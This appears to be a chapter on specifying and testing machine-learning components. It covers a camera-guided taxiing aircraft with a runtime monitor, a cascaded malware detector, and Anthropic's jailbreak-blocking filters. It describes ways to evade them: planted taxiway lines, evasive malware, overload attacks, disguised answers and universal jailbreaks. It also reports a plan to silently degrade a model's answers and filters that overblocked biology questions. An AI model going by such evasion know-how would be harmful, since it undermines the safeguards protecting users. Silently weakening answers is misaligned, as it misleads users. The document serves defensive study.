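The guarantee also depends on the model of the aircraft, in which every command has exactly one effect, so the list of past commands determines the aircraft's position. The monitor's seven states are the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach without breaking a limit. The monitor calculates the position from the starting point and the commands, without measuring where the aircraft actually is.

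Suppose the aircraft points 5 degrees to the right, which counts as straight in the model, and the network keeps reporting "centre, straight". The monitor accepts every report, but a real aircraft on that heading moves 8 metres sideways within about 90 metres of travel and leaves the taxiway.

A monitor that also received the aircraft's true position could catch this. Păsăreanu and colleagues also generated an assumption that uses the true position, and they mention other sensors as a possible source for it. But the aircraft uses a camera because it may not have its position from elsewhere, so this monitor needs equipment that the simpler one was meant to work without.

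### Probabilities from 11,108 pictures

A second approach is to calculate how often the network's mistakes add up to a breach. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures with known positions and counted how often it confused one state with another. For example, the aircraft was heading straight in 7,035 pictures, and the network reported this correctly in 4,748 of them (67.5 per cent). The team then replaced the camera and the network with a table of such probabilities and used PRISM, a standard program, to calculate the chance that the aircraft eventually breaks a limit.

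This model has five positions instead of three. Based on its published probabilities, the aircraft has about a 1 per cent chance of breaking a limit within the first two commands, compared with 8 per cent in the three-position model. Both models describe the same aircraft and use the same pictures, but the aircraft needs fewer steps to reach the edge in the three-position model. Such figures are useful for comparing two designs within one model, but they are a poor guide to how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway.

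The team used the model to evaluate a guard inside the network. From a separate set of 5,554 pictures, they extracted patterns of internal activity that occur when the network is badly wrong. If a picture produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another, up to ten times, before it aborts. The guard discarded 17.9 per cent of the pictures, which reduced the average error from 1.19 to 1.07 metres and from 7.9 to 6.4 degrees. The chance of a breach within two commands fell from 1 per cent to about 0.4 per cent.

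The improvement from the guard is uneven. When the aircraft was slightly to the right, the network recognised this in 66 per cent of all pictures but only 63 per cent of those that passed the guard. SMIRK's anomaly detector similarly improved one figure but made the system worse for one group of cases.

The model also assumes that rejections of successive pictures are independent, which puts the probability of ten in a row at 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if the low sun caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine as well.

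Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate confidence intervals to account for the limited number of pictures, but the calculation became too slow beyond four steps. The network made no blatant errors, such as mistaking left for right, in the 398 pictures from the far left, but this only rules out error rates above 0.75 per cent there, at 95 per cent confidence. Closer to the centreline, their table shows that it mistook left for right eight times, although they conclude that it makes no blatant errors.

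### Can anyone state a property of images?

The monitor and the probability model both avoid having to prove the rule's second premise, that the camera and the network always satisfy the assumption. A direct proof would have to show, for example, that the network gives one of the three allowed reports whenever the aircraft is on the right and heading right. It would have to cover every picture the camera could take from there, including at night, in rain, with worn paint or with a lorry in view. Each picture consists of 216,000 colour values, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show a taxiway from that position.

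In *Assumption Generation*, Păsăreanu and colleagues call the proof infeasible because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. Weaker proofs are possible. Existing programs can prove that small changes to a given picture do not change a network's answer, but they work only for networks of modest size and do not cover most possible pictures. Another group verified the path of a camera-guided vehicle in a single three-dimensional scene, with one set of conditions and one model of the camera. Both approaches replace "every picture from this position" with a smaller set that a computer can describe. The proof is valid for that set, but researchers still have to test whether the set resembles a real airport.

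This seriously weakens the argument for contracts, but they still have some use. Engineers can prove the first premise, which is about ordinary code and a model of the aircraft. They then know which property of the network they need evidence for, even if that evidence comes from tests. Without the first premise, a team might spend its effort on heading errors at the centreline, which do little harm.

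### When an attacker chooses the pictures

The closed-loop probabilities assume that the pictures in operation come from the same distribution as the test pictures, and that each is an independent sample. An attacker violates both conditions. In the three-step example, a network with independent errors in 1 per cent of its reports keeps the aircraft on the taxiway for a million reports on average, but an attacker who can cause errors at will can force it off in three. Collecting more ordinary pictures makes the million-report estimate more precise but doesn't change how many errors the attacker needs.

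The monitor withstands an attacker better, because the calculation behind it already allowed for any report from the network. Within the model, an attacker who controls every report cannot steer the aircraft off the taxiway. The attacker can still stop the aircraft with two reports, one that makes it turn right and one that fails to turn it back. An airport might accept a few aborted journeys, but an attacker could repeat the attack on every aircraft that passes the same spot.

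Outside the model, the best attack on the monitor is to make the network send a steady series of harmless-looking reports. For instance, a false line on the ground might lead the network to report "centre, straight" while the aircraft follows the wrong line, and these reports would not trigger the monitor.

A requirement for robustness to attacks should specify what the attacker can place on or beside the taxiway and how many consecutive pictures it can appear in. Testers should judge complete journeys with the monitor running, and count both departures from the taxiway and aborts. They should include attacks that produce only allowed reports from the network. If the monitor uses satellite positioning as a second source, the threat model must specify whether the attacker can interfere with that too.

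### Assurance levels and independent backups

Aviation engineers decide how much evidence a part needs based on the worst effect its failure could have. Under established standards, that effect determines the part's development assurance level. For large aircraft, guidance also limits how often the failure may occur.

| Worst effect of the failure | Assurance level | Highest average probability per flight hour |
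|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually many deaths and loss of the aircraft | A | 1 in 1 billion |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | B | 1 in 10 million |
| Major: much less safety margin, possible injuries | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | D | 1 in 1,000 |
| No effect on safety | E | No limit |

The level, like the ratings for car software, is not an error rate for the program. Neither TaxiNet paper assigns a level. The right level would depend on the aircraft's speed, what is beside the taxiway and whether a pilot can intervene.

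Suppose that leaving the taxiway counts as hazardous and that the network in the three-step example sends one report per second. To demonstrate the required rate of 1 in 10 million per hour directly, testers would need 30 million hours without a departure. If errors are independent, the chance of a departure per hour is about 3,600 × *p*³, where *p* is the error rate per report, so an error rate of 1 in 3,300 meets the target. Testers can support that rate with about 10,000 pictures and no errors. The contract therefore replaces an impossible test with one that takes about a week, but only if errors are independent, and a single worn stretch of paint could make them dependent.

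An independent backup monitor can also loosen the requirement on the network. If the monitor catches 999 of 1,000 dangerous sequences, the network can be allowed to produce one every 10,000 hours instead of one every 10 million. This calculation fails if the monitor misses the same sequences that the network gets wrong.

ARP4754A, the standard for developing aircraft systems, similarly gives credit for independence. If a catastrophic failure requires errors in two independent parts, engineers may develop both at level B, or one at level A and the other at a level as low as C, provided that the second part alone could not cause damage that calls for a higher level. This suits a learned component, because a monitor with seven states is small enough for the strictest conventional methods. But TaxiNet's simple monitor would be unlikely to earn full credit, because it gets all its information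 about the outside world from the network, and only its program code is independent.

A pilot is another possible backup. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, warns in a paper for aviation authorities that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The pilot needs an alert, training and a workable way to take over. On a taxiway, the requirement should also give the pilot enough time after the alert to act before the aircraft reaches the edge.

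### European guidance and the unfinished standard

EASA distinguishes systems that assist people (Level 1), act under human oversight (Level 2), or operate with little or no human intervention (Level 3). An aircraft that follows TaxiNet while a pilot watches would probably be Level 2. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. The proposed next issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comments until 12 August, adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning.

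The guidance does address individual components. EASA's first concept paper, from 2021, listed separate checks on the learning process, on the version of the model that runs in the aircraft, and on the requirements allocated to the "AI/ML constituent", the part of the system that contains the model. In its 2026 paper, EASA asks for evidence that the system works within a declared operational domain, including robustness tests and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how the operator will notice cyber threats after deployment. These questions are meant to open a discussion with the developer and don't include thresholds.

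EASA's guidance calls the evidence about a model's data and training "learning assurance". Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center build a framework on this idea in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). A generated assumption like TaxiNet's could be the requirement that this evidence has to support, at least where engineers have a good model of everything around the network.

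Binding rules are being developed. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which according to its summary sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal classifies systems by how much authority they have and adjusts the assurance requirements to the effect on safety. It is a general framework, and a second proposal is to connect it to the existing rules for each area of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. It was not yet on EASA's list of proposals at the end of May, and in September Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency as still moving towards such requirements.

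The industry's own standard for aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning is late. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983, and it will cover both development and assurance. According to EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025), it connects to the standard for aircraft safety assessments and deals with formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind the TaxiNet proofs. The draft was open for comments in August and September 2025, when the two bodies were aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026 as the target.

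The working group is preparing a separate report on information security for AI-based systems, which will cover attacks. It has the same target date, while the supporting material and use cases for ED-324 will follow in June 2027. As with the separate standards for cars, someone will have to turn the threat analysis into a requirement on the network. A false line painted on a taxiway concerns both the security staff, who know who could paint it, and the developers of the network and monitor, who are the only ones able to find out how many pictures of it the aircraft can tolerate.

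## A malware detector in three stages

A virus scanner usually runs several detectors in order, from the least computationally intensive to the most. TaxiNet's contract had to cover the errors of one network, but a scanner's requirements also have to cover the decision to stop early, because a file that an early stage clears never reaches the later ones.

Engineers call this design a cascade. Viola and Jones used one to find faces in photos in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (2004). A quick test can discard over half of an image and keep 99 per cent of the faces, so slower tests only have to examine the rest. Their detector has 38 tests. If each kept 99 per cent of the faces that reached it, only 68 per cent would pass all 38, so each test can lose only a tiny share.

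Antivirus companies reveal little about how their products combine such stages, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built their own detector, OBELISK, based on what the companies have published. Their paper, *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, compares 37 versions of it.

### From signatures to emulation

OBELISK first looks for signatures. Its blocklist has 236 rules that describe byte patterns from known malware, and its allowlist has the fingerprints of 2,648 Windows system files. A match on either list determines the file's classification within hundredths of a second.

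If nothing matches, a static model made of 1,000 decision trees examines the file without running it. The model uses features such as the file's structure and the text inside it to calculate a probability *p* that the file is malware. Extracting the features takes about 0.26 seconds.

The last stage runs the file in an emulator, a program that imitates Windows, and records what the file does. A neural network called the behaviour model then classifies the record. Emulation takes about 8.1 seconds, roughly 30 times as long as the static analysis.

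A threshold δ determines which files go to the emulator. The static model clears a file if *p* ≤ δ, blocks it if *p* ≥ 1 − δ, and passes on everything in between. With δ = 0.003, it clears files at or below 0.3 per cent and blocks those at or above 99.7 per cent. The team tried twelve values of δ from 0.0001 to 0.037. Larger values send fewer files to the emulator.

The standard design has a single threshold. The static model blocks files that score above it and sends all others to the emulator, including every benign file that is not on the allowlist.

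| Configuration | Thresholds on the static model | Training files for the static model | Training records for the behaviour model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV1 | Two | 100,212 | 67,611 |
| OBV2 | Two | 79,319 | 67,611 |
| OBV3 | Two | 79,319 | 3,373 to 59,461, depending on δ |

The smaller training sets leave out files that an earlier stage has already settled. The training malware dates from January 2022, and the 17,495 malicious test files date from April 2022. The test set also has 19,809 benign files, about half of them from 2024. The team set every version to a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent.

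### Cost and detection without an attack

The standard version takes at least 4 seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as most of the others. Nearly all of that time goes to emulation, which takes 8.1 seconds per file and is needed for the roughly 47 per cent of test files that the behaviour model correctly classifies, adding an average of 3.8 seconds across the test set. With two thresholds, the static model classifies about 80 per cent of the files by itself.

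The standard version, OBV1 and OBV2 each take at least 100 hours to train, most of it spent on emulation. OBV3 with the largest δ needs only 3,373 records, which take less than 8 hours to produce at 8.1 seconds each. It still detects about 96 per cent of the malware, nearly as much as the best version, so anyone who tested only accuracy and speed would choose it.

### Detection under attack

In all four of the study's threat models, the attacker doesn't know δ and alters malware without changing what it does. The attacker may know nothing about the detector and practise on a substitute, or may know the signatures, the static model, or both.

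The team altered 700 malicious files in several ways and counted a file as detected only if the system caught every altered version. This worst-case rate is stricter than an average across attacks. If two attacks each get 30 per cent of the files past the system, with no overlap, the average detection rate is 70 per cent but the worst-case rate is 40 per cent.

By this measure, the standard version was the most robust under all but one threat model, where it tied for first. OBV1 and OBV2 came next, and OBV3 was the weakest. Even so, OBV3's best setting detected, on average, only slightly fewer attacked files than the standard version, a difference of less than 10 per cent. With the largest δ, OBV3's behaviour model stopped almost none of the attacks that had got past the first two stages.

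Signatures protected the standard version surprisingly well while they were secret. They stopped about 75 per cent of the attacks, often because the attacker's own additions matched a rule. The share fell to about 25 per cent when the attacker knew the signatures and could avoid such additions.

An earlier experiment seemed to favour smaller training sets, but signatures may explain its result. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, found that a system whose model had learned only from files without a signature match resisted attacks better than a model trained on all files. That system also had signatures in front of its model, while the model trained on all files had none. All versions in the 2026 study have signatures.

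The true detection rates under attack are probably lower than those in the study. The team designed its attacks against the first two stages or a substitute and then tried them on the whole system, because waiting for the emulator at every step would have taken too long. The team did not attack the behaviour model directly. An attacker who knew δ could also aim below it, which would hurt the versions with two thresholds most.

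### The miss rate of a cascade

A short formula shows why the early stage matters so much. Let *c* be the share of malware that the early stage wrongly clears, *f* the share that it passes on, and *m* the late stage's miss rate on the files it receives. The early stage blocks the rest. The cascade's miss rate is then

*M* = *c* + *f* × *m*.

The figures in this example are invented:

| Malware | Cleared early (*c*) | Passed on (*f*) | Late stage's miss rate (*m*) | Total missed (*M*) | Missed with a perfect late stage |
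|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 10% | 30% | 5% | 2% |
| Attacked | 30% | 40% | 60% | 54% | 30% |

Improving the late stage can only reduce *m*. Even if that stage never made a mistake, 30 per cent of the attacked files would get through because they never reach it. A chain of filters avoids this weakness if each filter can block a request but none can approve it on its own.

Testers have to measure *m* on the files that the early stage passes on. These are the difficult ones, so a behaviour model that misses 10 per cent of all malware might miss half of the malware among them. In *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy*, Athey, Sawmya and Shavit (2025) calculate their cascade's detection rate by multiplying the rates of its stages, but warn that the stages' errors may be correlated.

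An attack on the early stage can also raise *m*. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied an image classifier in which a small model on a device passes uncertain pictures to a large model in the cloud. The attack altered pictures solely to make the small model uncertain, but it also lowered the large model's accuracy on the same 999 pictures from 90.6 to 82.4 per cent.

### Why a middle threshold resists attacks best

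OBV1 and OBV2 were most robust at δ values of about 0.003 and 0.005, in the middle of the range. Judging by the formula, this is probably because lowering δ narrows both the range in which the static model clears files and the range in which it blocks them. The late stage can then catch some malware that the static model would have cleared, but if it is weak, it may also miss some that the static model would have blocked.

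Suppose the late stage misses 60 per cent of attacked files. When δ is large, lowering it slightly might pass on 20 files that the static model would have cleared and 2 that it would have blocked. The late stage catches 8 of the 20 and misses about 1 of the 2, so the system catches more files overall. When δ is small, the same step might pass on 1 file that the static model would have cleared and 10 that it would have blocked. The system then catches less than one extra file on average and misses 6 that the static model would have blocked.

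A designer could avoid this conflict by setting the two thresholds separately. The standard version is the extreme case of this, since its static model cannot clear anything and *c* is zero at that stage. Ponte and colleagues recommend it where a delay of several seconds is acceptable. For faster responses, they suggest OBV1 with δ at about 0.003, if the developer has the resources for the training.

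Thresholds can also fail without an attacker. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) gradually degraded the images given to a two-model cascade. The cascade's accuracy fell from 92 per cent to between 80 and 85 per cent, yet the small model passed only 34 to 39 per cent of the images to the large model, down from about 50 per cent. An operator who monitored only the large model's load would have missed the drop in accuracy.

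### Cylance's favoured files

Cylance's antivirus product shows how a rule meant to protect harmless files can undermine a detector. The product classified files with a neural network and had additions that worked like an allowlist. In July 2019, security researchers found that it seemed to favour files associated with one harmless program. They added material from that program to 384 malicious files and, according to SecurityWeek, reported success with over 83 per cent. Cylance disputed that the method worked universally and reported a 50 per cent success rate in its own tests.

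Cylance distributed a patch within three days. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the company added checks for manipulated features to the code that reads files, changed the model to detect when some features carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Cylance considered the problem fully solved. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published method and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to bypass the detector.

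All three changes concern the model and its inputs. None adds an independent detector to check files the model classifies as safe, although the centre advises developers to keep using signatures and other conventional methods alongside machine learning.

OBELISK's allowlist is safer because it compares a fingerprint of the whole file, which changes if anyone adds anything to the file. But the static model's lower threshold has a weakness similar to Cylance's, since enough harmless-looking features can push a malicious file's score below δ.

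### Attacks on response time

Attacks slowed OBELISK down even when they failed to get malware through. The altered files were larger, so feature extraction took longer, and those without a verdict after the first two stages had to go through the emulator.

Ponte and colleagues leave deliberate overload attacks to future work, but a rough calculation shows that a small rise in traffic could overload the emulator. One emulator can process about 444 files an hour. If a service receives 4,000 files an hour and passes on 5 per cent, the emulator has 200 to process. An attacker who sends 300 more files an hour, all designed to leave the static model uncertain, raises total traffic by 7.5 per cent. The emulator then receives 500 files an hour, and its queue grows by 56 files every hour.

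The attack in *GateDrain* raised the share of pictures that the image classifier passed on to the large model from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent. In a simulation where half of the traffic came from the attacker, the large model had to do only about 1.6 times as much work, but that was all it could handle. The 99th-percentile response time for honest users' requests to the large model rose from 0.17 to 1.7 seconds.

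Whether a slowdown matters depends on the rest of the system. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) list the relevant factors as spare capacity, time limits, queues, and how the system handles late results. They advise developers to limit the work that enters a computationally intensive stage, because limiting the results that leave it comes too late.

Such a limit also affects honest users. In *GateDrain*, an overall cap on requests from users without a verified account kept the large model fast but turned away 52 per cent of these users' legitimate requests. For those requests, the device could still use the small model's answer. A malware detector has no such harmless substitute, because it must clear the file, block it or make the user wait.

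The ransomware Bad Rabbit began to spread in October 2017. According to Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017), an early model in the company's antivirus software gave the file an 81.6 per cent probability of being malware. The threshold for blocking was 90 per cent, so the software let the file run while a later stage analysed it. The later stage put the probability at 90.7 per cent, and blocking began 14 minutes after the first case, when the ransomware had already reached nine users. A test of the models alone would have counted the file as detected even though it had already run, so a later stage should get credit only for files that the system holds until that stage reaches a verdict.

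### Requirements for the stages and the thresholds

The limits in this table are invented. They assume an attacker who knows the signatures, the static model and both thresholds.

| Part | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | No clearing without a match of the whole file, and false alarms on at most 1 in 2,000 benign files | New benign software after every change of rules |
| Static model | At most 4 in 100 attacked malicious files cleared, and at most 20 passed on | Attacks designed against the model and the signatures together |
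| Thresholds | Separate values for clearing and blocking, and an alert if the share passed on rises or falls sharply | Recent files, and attacks that aim just below the clearing threshold |
| Behaviour model | At most 30% of the attacked files it receives missed | Only files that the static model has passed on |
| Emulator | A verdict within 60 seconds for 99 in 100 files, and a limit on files from each sender | A flood of files designed to reach the emulator, from one sender and from many |
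| Whole detector | At most 10 in 100 attacked malicious files allowed to run, and at most 1 in 100 benign files blocked | Complete runs from a file's arrival to the verdict |

The static model may miss 4 malicious files and the behaviour model may miss 30 per cent of the 20 it receives, or 6, which adds up to the 10 allowed for the whole detector. If the developers cannot get the static model below 8 missed files, the behaviour model may miss only 2 of its 20, or 10 per cent. If the static model misses more than 10, no behaviour model can bring the whole detector within its limit.

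The limit of 20 files passed on does not protect the emulator from overload. An attacker who only wants to cause delays doesn't need to get malware through, and may find it easier to leave the static model uncertain about a file than to make it classify the file as safe. The load test therefore needs its own attacks.

False alarms add up just as misses do. The roughly 2,700 rules in the 2025 experiment raised false alarms on 0.96 per cent of the benign test files. That used up nearly all of a 1 per cent allowance, and changing the model's threshold could not lower that rate. For OBELISK, the team discarded every rule that had raised a false alarm on the training files.

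The specification also has to cover files that crash a stage. The 2026 study left them out, but a product has to give a verdict on every file. Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024), in *SLIFER*, tested an earlier cascade whose behaviour stage alone failed on 39 to 45 per cent of files. On one dataset, treating unanalysable files as malicious raised detection from 89 to 96 per cent, but also raised false alarms from 6 to 26 per cent. The team chose to clear these files, which is understandable for ordinary traffic but helps an attacker who can make the emulator crash. Testers should therefore try to crash it and count every file that gets through as a miss.

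## A chatbot with filters before and after the model

The early stages of a malware detector can clear a file on their own, but in a chatbot with filters before and after the model, a harmful request has to get past the first filter, the model and the second filter. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published detailed tests of such a system, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers.

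The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer questions its developers trained it to refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, focus on universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons. A single answer is of limited use to a layperson building a weapon, because the work has many steps and all of them have to succeed. In the team's example of a 50-step process, help from an unfiltered model gives a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, and so about an 8 per cent chance of completing the process. The team assumes that filters lower the chance per step to 77 per cent, which reduces the chance of completing the process to about 2 in a million. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a person could ask again after a failed step, but the example shows why the team counts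 how many questions an attack unlocks.

### The path of a request

The input filter is a language model that reads the user's whole prompt and either blocks it or passes it on. It runs before the chatbot answers, so it has to judge a chemistry question from the wording alone. If the prompt passes, the chatbot's model either answers it or refuses.

The output filter receives the answer but not the question. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate exceeds a threshold. Users see the answer as the model writes it, so if the filter stops it late, part of it is already on the screen.

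Neither filter can determine who is asking or why, or detect a task that someone has spread over many conversations. Because the filters screen for forbidden subjects, they also do little against prompt injection, where the attacker's instruction may be as ordinary as "send this email".

Both filters learn from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects in plain English. Language models write example questions and answers for the entries, and the team adds translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. When a new threat appears, developers can update the list, generate new examples and retrain the filters without changing the chatbot's model.

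### The tests of 2025

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,200 to 7,400 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No attack got answers to all ten, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's answer to count. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so we can infer little from the result about a product that people would want to use.

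One participant did seem to succeed, but the cause was an error outside both filters. After the output filter flagged an answer, the software kept sending up to 128 more tokens. A test of the filter alone would have counted that attack as blocked.

The next version had smaller filters, a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. Machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the filters and 4.4 per cent with them. The filters increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent. They also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance. In a further 1.2 per cent of attacks, the output filter stopped the answer only after harmful information had already appeared.

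Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the public then had a week to try to jailbreak the system. The 339 participants who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had some help that a real attacker would lack, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. Even so, the 4.4 per cent from the automated test did not measure how long the system would last against many determined people.

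### One filter for the question and the answer

An output filter that receives only the model's answer cannot distinguish a harmless answer from a dangerous one when the difference depends on the question. For example, "Heat it gently for an hour and skim off the top" is good advice if "it" refers to jam, but dangerous if "it" refers to a poison. The question may also look harmless on its own, so each filter can be right about the text it receives while the exchange as a whole is dangerous.

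Sharma and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem and trained the input filter to block prompts that set up a code for the answer, but attackers still got through. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and checks the answer against it as the model writes. The existing input filter could do this without special training.

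Attacks that disguise the answer also make the model less competent. Its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent under one such attack and to 32 per cent under another. The team worries about the difference between the two because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's competence even less.

The exchange classifier increased the compute used for filtering by 50 per cent, since a larger model now had to read the answers as well. The team first reduced this with a cascade, in which an initial filter that uses less compute passes about 10 per cent of traffic to a better one. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4, but a factor of 3 came from a more efficient version of the better filter.

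The lightweight filter now accounted for most of the remaining computation, so the team replaced it with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot's model already calculates as it writes. For one medium-sized public model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe passes 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides whether to block.

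In the table, a severe break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost of the filters | Severe breaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
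| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is clear, since Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the last system adds only about 1 per cent to the cost of running a large model. It also reports 87 per cent fewer refusals, but this compares 0.05 per cent with an uncertain 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the separate filters in the table.

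The gain in robustness is less certain. The first system's rate of severe breaks is almost four times the last one's, but if both were equally easy to break, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. The team also replaced half the questions and raised the top reward between the campaigns. Reward programmes can miss jailbreaks too. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, but specialists outside the programme found some, with much effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the last system in 1,736 hours of testing.

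In the cheaper design, unlike the original, the probe clears about 94 per cent of traffic by itself, so the later stage cannot catch anything the probe wrongly clears, as with the malware detector.

### Filters that miss the same attacks

A second filter, like a second pedestrian detector, adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first. If both filters have the miss rate *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of attacks that gets past both is

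*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1, the chance that both filters miss is 1 per cent if their misses are independent (ρ = 0) and 10 per cent if they are identical (ρ = 1). Real filters are somewhere in between. At ρ = 0.5 the chance is 5.5 per cent, so the second filter provides half the benefit it would if misses were independent. Testing the filters separately measures *p* but not ρ.

Sharma and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded as they added each layer, using a sample of the prompts that participants had written against the prototype. The success rate was 16 per cent against a model without refusal training, 14 per cent against the trained model, 2 per cent with an input filter added and 0.5 per cent with both filters. The output filter let through a quarter of the successful attacks that the input filter had missed. Testing the output filter alone on all the prompts would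 show whether the two filters' misses are independent. They are if it also lets through a quarter of the attacks that succeed against the trained model without filters. If it lets through only 5 per cent of them, attacks that get past the input filter are more likely than others to get past the output filter.

The two filters will probably miss some of the same attacks, because both learned from the same constitution and so share any gaps in the subjects it lists. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers ranked attacks more alike than a classifier and the probe did, and that combining the classifier with the probe stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. The probe had learned from the same examples, so the difference is probably due to its reading the model's internal calculations instead of the text. A designer who wants independent filters should therefore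 vary their inputs as well as their training. But the team used a fixed collection of old attacks, and an attacker who searches for shared weaknesses pushes the share of attacks that pass both filters back towards 10 per cent.

Attackers can also build an attack against one layer at a time. Even if the layers' misses are independent, a joint miss rate of 1 per cent mainly delays attackers. Someone who makes 300 different attempts has a 95 per cent chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and can then reuse it. The failed attempts before that are the operator's best chance of noticing the attacker.

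### Reports on filters in use

Government testers still break the filters, though it takes them longer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies reported a universal jailbreak for every system tested. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

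According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI found universal jailbreaks in the filters around Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic changed the architecture in response. OpenAI also filters in two steps. Cunningham and colleagues write that a fast model checks whether a text concerns biology, and a second model, which uses more compute, then examines the texts that do. AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities when it tested both companies' biological safeguards.

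Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of illicit copying, involved Claude Fable 5, which has the company's strictest filters, or the related Mythos models. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that period, and nobody can count the attacks that succeed unnoticed.

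### Requirements on the filters

For the whole system, a limit on the attacker's effort is more informative than a percentage. For example, the requirement could be that ten specialists who know the design must not find a universal jailbreak within 500 hours. (This and the other limits here are invented.) The filters still need percentages. Each might be allowed to miss at most 10 per cent of adaptive attacks, with at most 2 per cent missed by both, measured on the same attacks. If each filter misses 10 per cent, the second limit allows a correlation of only about 0.11 between their misses. Testers should attack the finished product, including the software that cuts off an answer. Frequent tests are becoming more practical. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had met its goal of an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as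 all participants in its reward programme together.

False refusals need a separate limit for each subject. If one question in 2,000 concerns toxicology, a filter that blocks all of them has a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent and is useless to toxicologists. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, for example, its filters blocked almost all biology questions, because Anthropic preferred to release the model early and refine the filters later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and retraining reduced these blocks by about 85 per cent in August. A company can lose customers by overblocking. The founder of one firm told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

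When a filter blocks a request, the system should tell the user that it did, roughly which subject triggered it, which model wrote the answer and how to appeal. Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to a less capable model. That model needs its own test because it receives the requests that the filter flags.

On one subject, the development of advanced language models, Anthropic at first planned to make Fable 5's answers less effective without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The blogger Willison (2026) objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies, and many researchers protested. A day later, Willison reported that the company had apologised and would make the intervention visible. Secrecy can keep attackers from learning which attempts have failed. But an honest user may act on a bad answer, and outside testers can't tell a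 weak model from a hidden filter. It seems a better compromise to tell users when the filter intervenes but withhold its score and the words that triggered it.

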